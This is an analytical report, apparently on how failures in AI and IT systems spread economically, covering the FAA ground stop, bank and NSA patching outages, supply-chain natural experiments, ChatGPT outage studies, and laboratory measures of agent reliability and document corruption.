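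Responsibility for preventing the failure remains in dispute. Duffy also blamed poor monitoring of the network and conceded that the FAA had not supervised its contractor closely enough. He asked the department's inspector general to investigate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) quotes his memo, which raises possible problems with testing, installation and monitoring, as well as "potential misrepresentations" by L3Harris. The company said it welcomed the inquiry.

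Duffy and L3Harris disagree about access to the network's logs. In The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026), Duffy says he can't get them because L3Harris owns them. L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if the officials could read the logs but not copy them.

Everyone involved has money at stake. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to sustain the network, and HPE's shares fell 4.5% on the first trading day after the ground stop. The administration is asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Within three days of the failure, before anyone had established the cause, Duffy said on television that he wanted a new network without L3Harris. Bedford's account is still preliminary, but it includes dates and a physical cable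 fault that investigators can check.

#### Why officials excluded AI

Some people suspected SMART, an AI system that the FAA had recently introduced. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Duffy said on the evening of the failure that SMART could not have affected what happened. It gives recommendations to controllers and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to follow aircraft. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, added that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI.

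Both men spoke within hours of the failure, when nobody knew its cause, so their assurances are weak evidence by themselves. The later accounts from Bedford, L3Harris and HPE are better evidence. They differ about the device, but all of them concern network hardware and its settings, and none involves a prediction or decision by AI. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports Duffy's statement that L3Harris was replacing the copper line because it was about to be discontinued, so neither security flaws nor AI prompted the work.

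#### How many flights?

Published counts of cancelled flights range from about 9,000 to more than 20,000.

| Cancelled flights | Who counted | Period | Flights included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,082 | FAA | 13 November | Major airlines |
| 9,132 | FlightAware, a flight-tracking company | Apparently 13 November | Not stated |
| 12,462 | FAA | 13 November | All operators |
| More than 18,000 | Reuters | Three days | Not stated |
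| More than 20,000 | The Wall Street Journal | Not stated | Not stated |

The FAA's two numbers differ because the larger one includes smaller operators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives FlightAware's number, which is within 50 of the FAA's count for major airlines, so the two probably cover much the same flights. The Reuters total, which Travel Noire (2026) reports alongside the FAA's, includes the weekend, when airlines were still moving aircraft and crews back into place. The Wall Street Journal's total could cover more operators or more days.

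The reported length of the ground stop varies for a similar reason. The technical trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 pm, and departures resumed at 8:15 pm. Departures resumed 4 hours 21 minutes after the order and about 4 hours 45 minutes after the trouble began, so "more than four hours" and "nearly five hours" are both fair.

The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation in its count, so a loss estimate would have to subtract the number of cancellations on an ordinary November weekend. The Reuters figure is the best starting point for estimating damage over the whole weekend, because a one-day count leaves out passengers whose Saturday flight had no crew.

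### Banks and the NSA

The case for AI involvement is strongest for the bank and NSA outages, though the evidence is much thinner. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report based on three people familiar with private talks. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed software fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems, causing that week's outages. Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for security flaws, and they had reportedly hurried to fix these flaws because attackers have similar models. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified the report.

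The idea is plausible, partly because the number of patches has grown quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*, cites a CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff.

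More patches mean more outages even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 2% with 170 patches and about 13% with 1,400. The risk rises further if staff also have less time to test each patch. But this calculation may exaggerate the risk, because a monthly update combines many patches into one installation and no single bank runs all the software that Microsoft patches.

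In public, the organisations gave less specific explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed software errors and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance, according to a Russian news article, *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, testified to a House committee on 18 November that the week's failures were separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He added that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate.

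These statements are compatible with the private explanation but don't confirm it. A hurried patch can introduce a software error, and installing a patch counts as maintenance. But software errors and maintenance also happened regularly before anyone used AI to look for flaws.

The NSA's case is a little stronger than the banks'. Clayton told Fox Business that the agency's outage was linked to patching PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The article also cites a report by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that nobody outside knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw. So a senior official has publicly connected the outage to patching, but not to AI. The damage seems to have been small. The agency told staff to stagger their arrival at headquarters, and a source told The Record that classified work continued.

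Nobody has publicly named a patch, a flaw or an AI model behind any of the bank outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini on the record that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". But Warner's staff could have heard the same private explanations as The Washington Sun's sources, in which case the statement would not independently confirm the Sun's report.

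The people offering this explanation also stand to gain from it. A bank looks better if it blames an outage on urgent work to close dangerous security gaps than on bugs in its software. Nikesh Arora, who blamed some of the outages on a deluge of patches, runs Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The explanation may still be true, but these interests are a reason to seek documentary evidence for it.

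Accounts also differ on AI's role. The Washington Sun reported that AI found flaws and people hurried to correct them. According to TVN24's Polish report *Seria awarii w USA. Biały Dom wskazał ich przyczynę*, a White House official said that some outages came from companies securing their systems for fear of a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Companies could have done this even if people had found every flaw themselves. The Vanguard USA also cites two unnamed people who linked most of the outages to efforts to patch flaws rapidly "with AI". If they meant that AI wrote or installed the patches, an AI error could have been the original fault.

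If The Washington Sun's version is right, the AI models worked as intended and the harm came from the number of changes, which Hoffmann would call integration harm. This reading assumes that the flaws were real and that the models rated their urgency correctly. Forlini raises the possibility that a model overstated how serious some flaws were. In that case, a wrong output would have caused needless haste, and the case would be closer to malfunction.

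The banks almost certainly hold records that could settle much of this. A change log would show whether an outage began soon after a patch and ended when engineers removed it. The notice describing the flaw might credit whoever found it, and the testing record would show whether staff had skipped their usual checks. Bank regulators testified before a House committee in early December. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told the committee the Fed was working closely with banks on how they use AI to find and patch flaws. Her testimony supports the claim that banks use AI for patching, but it doesn't establish that this caused an outage.

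### Spread without a common cause

Senator Chuck Schumer said that so many failures within a few days were too coincidental to be business as usual, and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that assumption. Hurried patching can't explain the whole cluster, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and L3Harris was replacing an old telephone line. Part of the cluster may come from heavier news coverage, since a bank outage that would normally make a short local story becomes national news in the week after a ground stop. Counting serious bank outages the same way for every month of 2026 would show whether November was unusual.

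The Microsoft and FAA failures had no common cause, but both spread through their backup arrangements. Microsoft's second gateway was supposed to keep services apart, but when Teams moved, it ended up on the same servers as Exchange Online. Automatic rerouting then overloaded the servers that still worked. At the FAA, the flood travelled over the backup copper line, and controllers reported trouble on both main and backup lines. A firm that counts its backups without checking what they share will overestimate its protection.

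The FAA's network stabilized after L3Harris cut off two sites, and departures resumed the same evening. But Microsoft could not cut off a source, because by then the defect was active across most of the gateway and waiting requests overwhelmed each server that came back. Isolating the two sites quickly probably spared the airlines much worse disruption that weekend, although Duffy thought L3Harris should have found them sooner.

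As with the retry storm described earlier, each failure would have spread the same way whoever or whatever had made the original mistake. Faults made by AI could therefore spread just as far, but these two cases provide no evidence of how often AI makes such faults or whether it makes more of them than engineers do.

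## Natural experiments: measured spillovers from real disruptions

Storms, earthquakes and faulty updates disrupt some firms' suppliers but not others', more or less by chance. Researchers can then compare the customers of the disrupted suppliers with similar firms whose suppliers kept working, which economists call a natural experiment. This comparison can measure losses at firms that the original fault did not directly affect, which the case reports left out.

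Suppose a flood shuts a parts maker that supplies half the garages in a region. Sales at every garage had been growing by 5% a year. After the flood, growth falls to 1% at garages that bought from the flooded firm and to 4% at the others. Something else probably slowed every garage by 1 point, so the missing parts account for the remaining 3 points of the drop at the flooded firm's customers. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

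The comparison is fair only if both groups would have grown at similar rates without the flood. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. The flood must also affect the garages only through the missing parts. If it kept local motorists at home too, the estimate would wrongly include losses from a shortage of customers. The comparison group must also be unaffected. The gap between the groups overstates the total loss if the comparison group gains business from the garages without parts, and understates it if the comparison group loses business too.

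### Storms that stopped suppliers

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studies 41 American natural disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed companies in the United States must name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales, and the paper uses these disclosures to link suppliers to a sample of 2,051 customer firms. It excludes supplier-customer pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart, so that a single disaster was unlikely to hit both.

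Sales growth at suppliers in the disaster's path fell by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points for three quarters in a row. At their customers it fell by 3.1 points in the simplest comparison, and by 1.9 after allowing for trends in each state and industry. These suppliers accounted for about 2.5% of their customers' costs on average. If customers had lost output in proportion to that share, a 4-point fall at the supplier would have lowered customers' sales growth by 0.1 points. The measured fall was roughly 20 to 30 times larger. This fits Elliott and Jackson's short-run model, in which the scarcest input limits output, much better than it fits Hulten's rule.

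The loss depended heavily on whether customers could replace the input. Customers lost 4 to 5 percentage points of growth when the supplier made differentiated goods, but almost nothing when it made standard goods. Sorting suppliers by research spending or patents gave a weaker contrast, about 4 points against 2.

The most convincing check uses suppliers that a customer had dropped or had not yet hired. A disaster at one of these suppliers had no effect on the customer. If disasters hurt customers only by depressing a market they shared with the supplier, the effect should have appeared whether or not the two were doing business.

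Losses also reached the customer's other suppliers. For example, a tyre maker can apparently lose orders because a flood hit a brake maker with the same customer. Growth at these other suppliers fell by 3.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 4-point fall at suppliers that the disaster hit directly.

The main weakness is the sample, which covers only listed firms and relationships in which one customer matters a great deal to the supplier. Barrot and Sauvagnat got similar results from a different data set that wasn't restricted to listed firms, but the effect on customers' customers in that data was too small to distinguish from chance.

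### The 2011 earthquake

Losses spread further in Japan after the earthquake of March 2011. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms, including who bought from whom before the earthquake. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. The researchers excluded every firm headquartered there and grouped the rest by how many supply links away from the disaster area they were. Firms five or more links away served as the comparison group.

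| Links from the disaster area | Fall in customers' growth (points) | Fall in suppliers' growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The Japanese study had one very large shock and far more firms, which may be why it detected indirect losses that the American one could not.

The nuclear accident at Fukushima reduced the electricity supply, so power shortages could have produced the same pattern. The researchers could test this because Japan's eastern grid runs at 50 hertz and its western grid at 60, and little power can cross between them. Western firms therefore kept their normal supply. When the analysis included only those firms, growth still fell in much the same pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the supply-chain links in their data.

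The records list the location of a firm's headquarters but not of its plants, so some of the customers may themselves have had factories in the disaster area. Among firms with a single plant, the fall at direct customers and suppliers was 2.3 points. That figure is safer than 3.8, though it covers only about half of the firms.

Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 points more slowly than firms in the rest of the country, which the disruption had also slowed. The fall at customers of disaster-area firms was larger, but the researchers measured it against only the most remote firms. The two figures therefore don't show that customers suffered more.

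### NotPetya's customers

In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya disabled computers at firms in many countries. It began as an attack, so it is not evidence about how accidents start. But *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) explains that it spread beyond its original target inadvertently. For customers of the infected firms, the effect was simply that a supplier had stopped operating.

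*Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared those customers with similar firms and found a "four-fold amplification of the initial drop in profits". Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. An earlier version of the paper reported that customers also lost more when the supplier made specialised inputs, which matches the evidence from the American storms.

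Affected customers used their cash reserves and bank credit lines to maintain investment and employment. This supports the idea that access to cash can keep a short disruption from becoming a permanent one. The attack still caused lasting changes in supply relationships.

The study covers a single event that began at a few firms. An infected supplier may also scare customers away in a way that a flooded one doesn't, so some of the loss may be specific to attacks.

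### Amplification between two and five

All three studies allow a rough calculation of amplification.

| Study | Unit | Loss at the origin | Total loss | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrot and Sauvagnat | Sales | $1.00 | $3.40 | 3.4 |
| Carvalho and colleagues | Points of GDP growth | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Crosignani and colleagues | Profits | 1 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

The first row uses an estimate that each dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales at their customers, which makes total losses 3.4 times the suppliers' own. The true ratio could be higher, because the estimate leaves out the customers' other suppliers. It could also be lower, because lost sales aren't the same as lost value. If suppliers add 60 cents of value to each dollar of sales and customers add 30 cents, the ratio falls to 2.2.

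The Japanese figures come from a model of the economy, which gives a loss of 0.47 points, or 0.21 if firms inside the disaster area had no supply links with firms outside it. Carvalho and colleagues also estimated the direct loss from the disaster area's share of the economy, at about 0.1 points, which would make the amplification more than 4. The NotPetya amplification is 5 if "four-fold" means that customers alone lost four times as much as the infected firms, or 4 if it means that the total loss was four times as much.

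These ratios are far below the 200 in the invented chain of three firms with no slack, and close to the 5 in the version where the firms had stock, a manual fallback and time to catch up. Real firms evidently have some protection on average. But an average of 3 could come from many disruptions that did not spread and a few with a ratio of 30, and the rare large ones matter most to an insurer.

Customers don't seem to have made up the lost sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured growth against the same quarter a year earlier, so even a return to the old level would have appeared as unusually fast growth a year after the fall. They found no such rebound. Customers' share prices fell by about 1.1% over the 51 trading days around a disaster, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.4% at unaffected firms, so investors also seem to have expected a real loss. The Japanese study used annual sales,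 so work that firms postponed but completed within the same year would not have counted as a loss.

These disruptions were much longer than a typical software outage. In the American data, customers' growth didn't clearly fall until the third quarter after the disaster, two quarters after the suppliers' growth did. Stocks of parts may explain the delay. If so, a four-hour stoppage at a parts maker would usually be over before its customers noticed. But customers of an embedded AI service can't stockpile its future predictions, so they may stop within minutes. Multiplying the direct cost of an AI outage by 3.4 would therefore be a guess, and the result could be too high or too low.

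### CrowdStrike and 759 hospitals

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike reached Windows computers running its protective software in organisations around the world at almost the same time. The American Hospital Association told hospitals that day, in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption Across Industries* (2024), that the cause was a defect in a single content update, not an attack.

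CrowdStrike later explained that the update referred to 21 inputs while the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

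AI played no known part in this failure, which came from a defect in ordinary detection rules and the code that read them. The failure still closely resembles Cloudflare's outage, because in both cases a security company quickly distributed its own file containing more entries than the receiving program could handle.

The crashes were a common-mode failure that led to cascading disruptions in other services. Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that thousands of flights were delayed or cancelled, banking was disrupted, and Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, decided to cancel non-urgent surgery.

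Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured the effect on hospitals from outside, by checking which of the hospitals' internet-connected services had stopped responding. Their paper appeared in the peer-reviewed medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. At least 759 American hospitals had disruptions to a total of 1,098 services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers judged 239 of these services to be patient-facing, 169 to be relevant to hospital operations and 58 to research. More than half of the services were in none of these groups.

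The 759 were 34% of the hospitals measured, which implies a sample of about 2,200. According to This Week Health's *More Than 750 Hospitals Experienced Disruptions At Hands Of Crowdstrike Breach*, the median downtime was about five hours, and the affected functions included access to health records and imaging. ("Breach" is the wrong word, since nobody broke in.)

Some of the hospital services that stopped responding may have gone down because of a separate outage in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which began on the evening of 18 July, rather than because of CrowdStrike. Comparing hospitals that used CrowdStrike with those that used a rival product would help to separate the two causes. Checks from outside also miss systems that aren't connected to the internet, so the real number of disrupted services could be higher.

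The study counts services, not patients or dollars, so it doesn't provide an amplification figure. It also can't show how much treatment hospitals lost and how much they only postponed. A hospital can usually reschedule a cancelled knee operation, with some harm to the patient from the delay, but it can't go back and read a scan at the time a doctor needed it.

### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Outages at AI providers offer a more direct test of how much people depend on AI. They usually come without warning, and OpenAI publishes the times when ChatGPT is unavailable. Finance researchers were quick to use these times because exchanges record trades minute by minute. Their results are early, and some exist only as working papers or slides.

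In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compared individual investors' trading in five-minute periods during outages with their trading in other periods. Trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3% lower, about 4 fewer than the average of 65. The result held after He excluded outages shorter than half an hour and days with company news or major economic announcements.

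Trading in the market as a whole also fell, according to a study by Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University, which Chong describes in *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which makes sense if investors ask ChatGPT what the news means.

Other studies examine how investors use AI's answers. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that soon after ChatGPT's release, individual investors' trades began to follow the sentiment an AI model found in company information, and that they stopped following it during outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5% a year higher than other funds, and uses outages to test whether AI was the reason.

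The comparison fails if whatever caused the outage also affected trading directly. Many companies rely on the same cloud and network suppliers, so one fault could take down both ChatGPT and a broker's website. The broker's lost trades would look like evidence that traders depend on AI. A placebo test at times when nothing was down wouldn't reveal this problem.

Most of these studies also cover only ChatGPT, so an investor who switches to another model for an hour will look the same as one who never needed AI. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, summarised in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), extends the method to outages of Claude and Gemini, which could help distinguish dependence on one provider from dependence on AI in general.

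A fall in trading is also a poor measure of loss. Individual investors who trade less may save money, and those who wait for ChatGPT to return may place the same trades an hour later. Comparing the hours after an outage with ordinary hours would show how much trading investors only postponed. The 5.6% is best read as a rough measure of how much individual trading depended on ChatGPT at the time.

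### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated data protection law, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Developers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italian users' output fell by around 50% over the first two business days and then recovered. If they didn't make up the lost work later, they each lost about one day's output.

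*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), published a year later by the same economists, reported quite different results using daily instead of hourly data and a sample of more than 36,000 users. After the ban, less experienced developers in Italy produced more and better code, at least for a short time, while experienced developers became less productive on routine tasks. The later version should replace the earlier one, since the economists themselves have moved away from the 50% figure.

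Even the quick recovery in the first version may not show that developers could manage without AI. Use of tools for getting around the ban rose in Italy, so some developers probably regained access to ChatGPT. Those tools would not restore access if the provider itself failed.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) use the same ban to study open-source developers on GitHub, and measure shared knowledge and skills as well as code. The wider measure is sensible, because counting code alone would show only a loss for a developer who wrote less for a week but learned to solve a problem unaided.

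The ban also produced the largest estimate in this literature. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of less exposed firms. A firm valued at 15 years of profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks, so four weeks of lost work can't explain the gap. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter rules to follow, or the exposed firms may have differed in other ways.

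The same paper also makes a narrower, more persuasive comparison between analysts who covered the same Italian firm. During the ban, those based in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts. Both groups faced the same company news, so differences between firms can't explain the gap.

ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and most users simply typed questions into a chat window. We can therefore infer little from the results about firms that have since built a model into their billing or scheduling, where staff can't take over the work by hand without preparation.

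### Wrong outputs that keep flowing

Every disruption in these studies made something unavailable. VoxEU's *Input specificity and the propagation of idiosyncratic shocks in production networks* suggests that its results on storms plausibly extend to other trouble at a single firm, such as strikes or a change of management. An AI outage that stopped a supplier for weeks would be comparable, but an AI model that mislabelled the supplier's parts would not, because customers would have no shortage to respond to. They wouldn't draw down stock, borrow or look for another supplier until someone noticed the wrong labels.

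Alternative suppliers may therefore protect customers much less against wrong outputs than they did against storms and NotPetya. A garage that can buy from three parts makers gains nothing from that choice while it still trusts the one whose labels are wrong.

Some of the AI studies offer indirect evidence about wrong outputs. When less experienced Italian developers lost access to ChatGPT, the quality of their code rose, which suggests that its answers had been making their work worse while the service was running normally, though they may also have switched to easier tasks. The trading studies suggest that many investors act on the model's answers. If so, they would presumably act on wrong answers too, and investors who asked similar questions could make the same mistake at the same time.

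A natural experiment on a silent failure would need a known starting date and a group that didn't receive the faulty output. A staged release could provide both. Suppose a supplier sends a faulty address model to 250 parcel firms in March and to another 250 in April. Comparing the two groups' redelivery costs in March would give the direct loss, and comparing their customers' sales would give the spillover, as long as few customers used parcel firms from both groups. The supplier would have to publish which firms received the faulty version first, and it has little to gain by doing that.

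## Controlled experiments and simulations with AI systems

In a laboratory, researchers can introduce an error, repeat the task hundreds of times and compare every output with a known answer, instead of waiting for a supplier to admit a silent failure. The tests lose some realism because no customer loses money when one goes wrong. Such experiments have followed errors through one agent's long task, between agents in a group, across models from different companies and through simulated markets.

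### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task an agent can finish with a given chance of success:

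steps = ln(chance of success) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, gives it an even chance of finishing 693 steps, about ten times as many. But if the business needs a 99% chance of success, the more accurate agent can attempt only 10 steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple, repetitive task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then showed them the words one at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. They ran the task 100 times on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns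 in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to contain more or fewer past mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn at the required 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

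The experiment tested 2025 models on a task better suited to a spreadsheet. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. Their scoring also gives no credit for repaired mistakes. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, but if it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy becomes 99.9% and its chance rises to 90%.

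Errors also cluster because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the rest. Applying the formula to its average accuracy of 97.45% gives an 8% chance of completing 100 steps. In fact, the agent completes about 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 46% overall. A third of all runs fail in the first 20 steps, and a third of the remaining runs fail in the next 80. The agent seems to become more reliable during a run, although its accuracy on each kind of task stays the same.

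### Usual success and dependable success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and run the agent six times on each. They then fit a curve of the agent's success rate against task length, which is the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents usually work much faster than people on these tasks.

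In METR's tests, errors clustered strongly by task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao (2026) cites this result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

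An agent that fails at a job will often fail again on a second attempt. The same pattern helps a business that needs one job done repeatedly. With a constant failure rate, requiring four successes in a row should cut the 50% horizon to a quarter, because four runs contain four times as many chances to fail. Merlet Echavarría found that the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons roughly measures the difference between usual and dependable success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fits, with an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes,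 so its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure as 25 minutes.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that newer agents are becoming less dependable relative to their usual performance. In a list of cautions published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors points out that the curve has only two adjustable parameters. Better results on very hard tasks can therefore tilt it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent does no worse on easy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in the success rate could greatly shift an 80% horizon in that range.

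Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Zhao replies that the success curve can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising, as in the example above.

Even an 80% success rate may be far too low for a business. METR notes in its list that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and almost perfect scoring. If 2% of the tasks were broken, the method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Ord reports that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

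The 50% time horizons are uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth trend was robust, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

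Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' own tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These estimates may be biased because OpenAI was assessing its own products, but it had little reason to understate their success.

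METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can't score work like that, so a business that delegates it to AI depends on a person to notice a bad result.

### Damage in delegated documents

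In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured damage to office documents without writing a reference answer for every edit. They asked a model to edit a document and then, in a separate session, to reverse the edit. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage.

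The study tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music. Each test consisted of ten round trips of two edits each. The scoring compared meaning, so changing 200 g of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kg lost no points, while changing it to 800 g lost many. The table shows the three best models and one older one. A large failure is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

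| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 71.5, and its losses came mostly in bursts. If it had lost 5.7% of the remaining content on every round trip, its score would have ended at about 56. Across the models, large failures accounted for roughly 80% or more of the damage, while many other round trips were almost perfect.

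This makes the damage easy to miss. Only 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a large failure in the first round trip, and another 41% had their first large failure later, so a manager who checked only the first result would usually have seen nothing alarming. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly left it in place but introduced errors. An accountant may notice a missing page, but a wrong figure in a complete ledger looks like any other, and the next program to read the ledger will use it.

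Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Giving models tools to read files and run code lowered final scores by an average of 6 points across the four models tested. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up for that test, so a better one might have helped. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss.

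The experiment asked models to split and merge the same ledger ten times, but real users rarely do this or ask a model to undo its work. No person reviewed the results, so the experiment measures the damage but not how much of it a user would have missed. The newest models tested date from early 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 points in 16 months, so later models may well do better.

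### One mistake in a group of agents

Some companies divide a job among several agents that exchange messages and combine their answers. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), researchers took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly, then instructed one agent to give a wrong answer. They counted how often the group's final answer became wrong.

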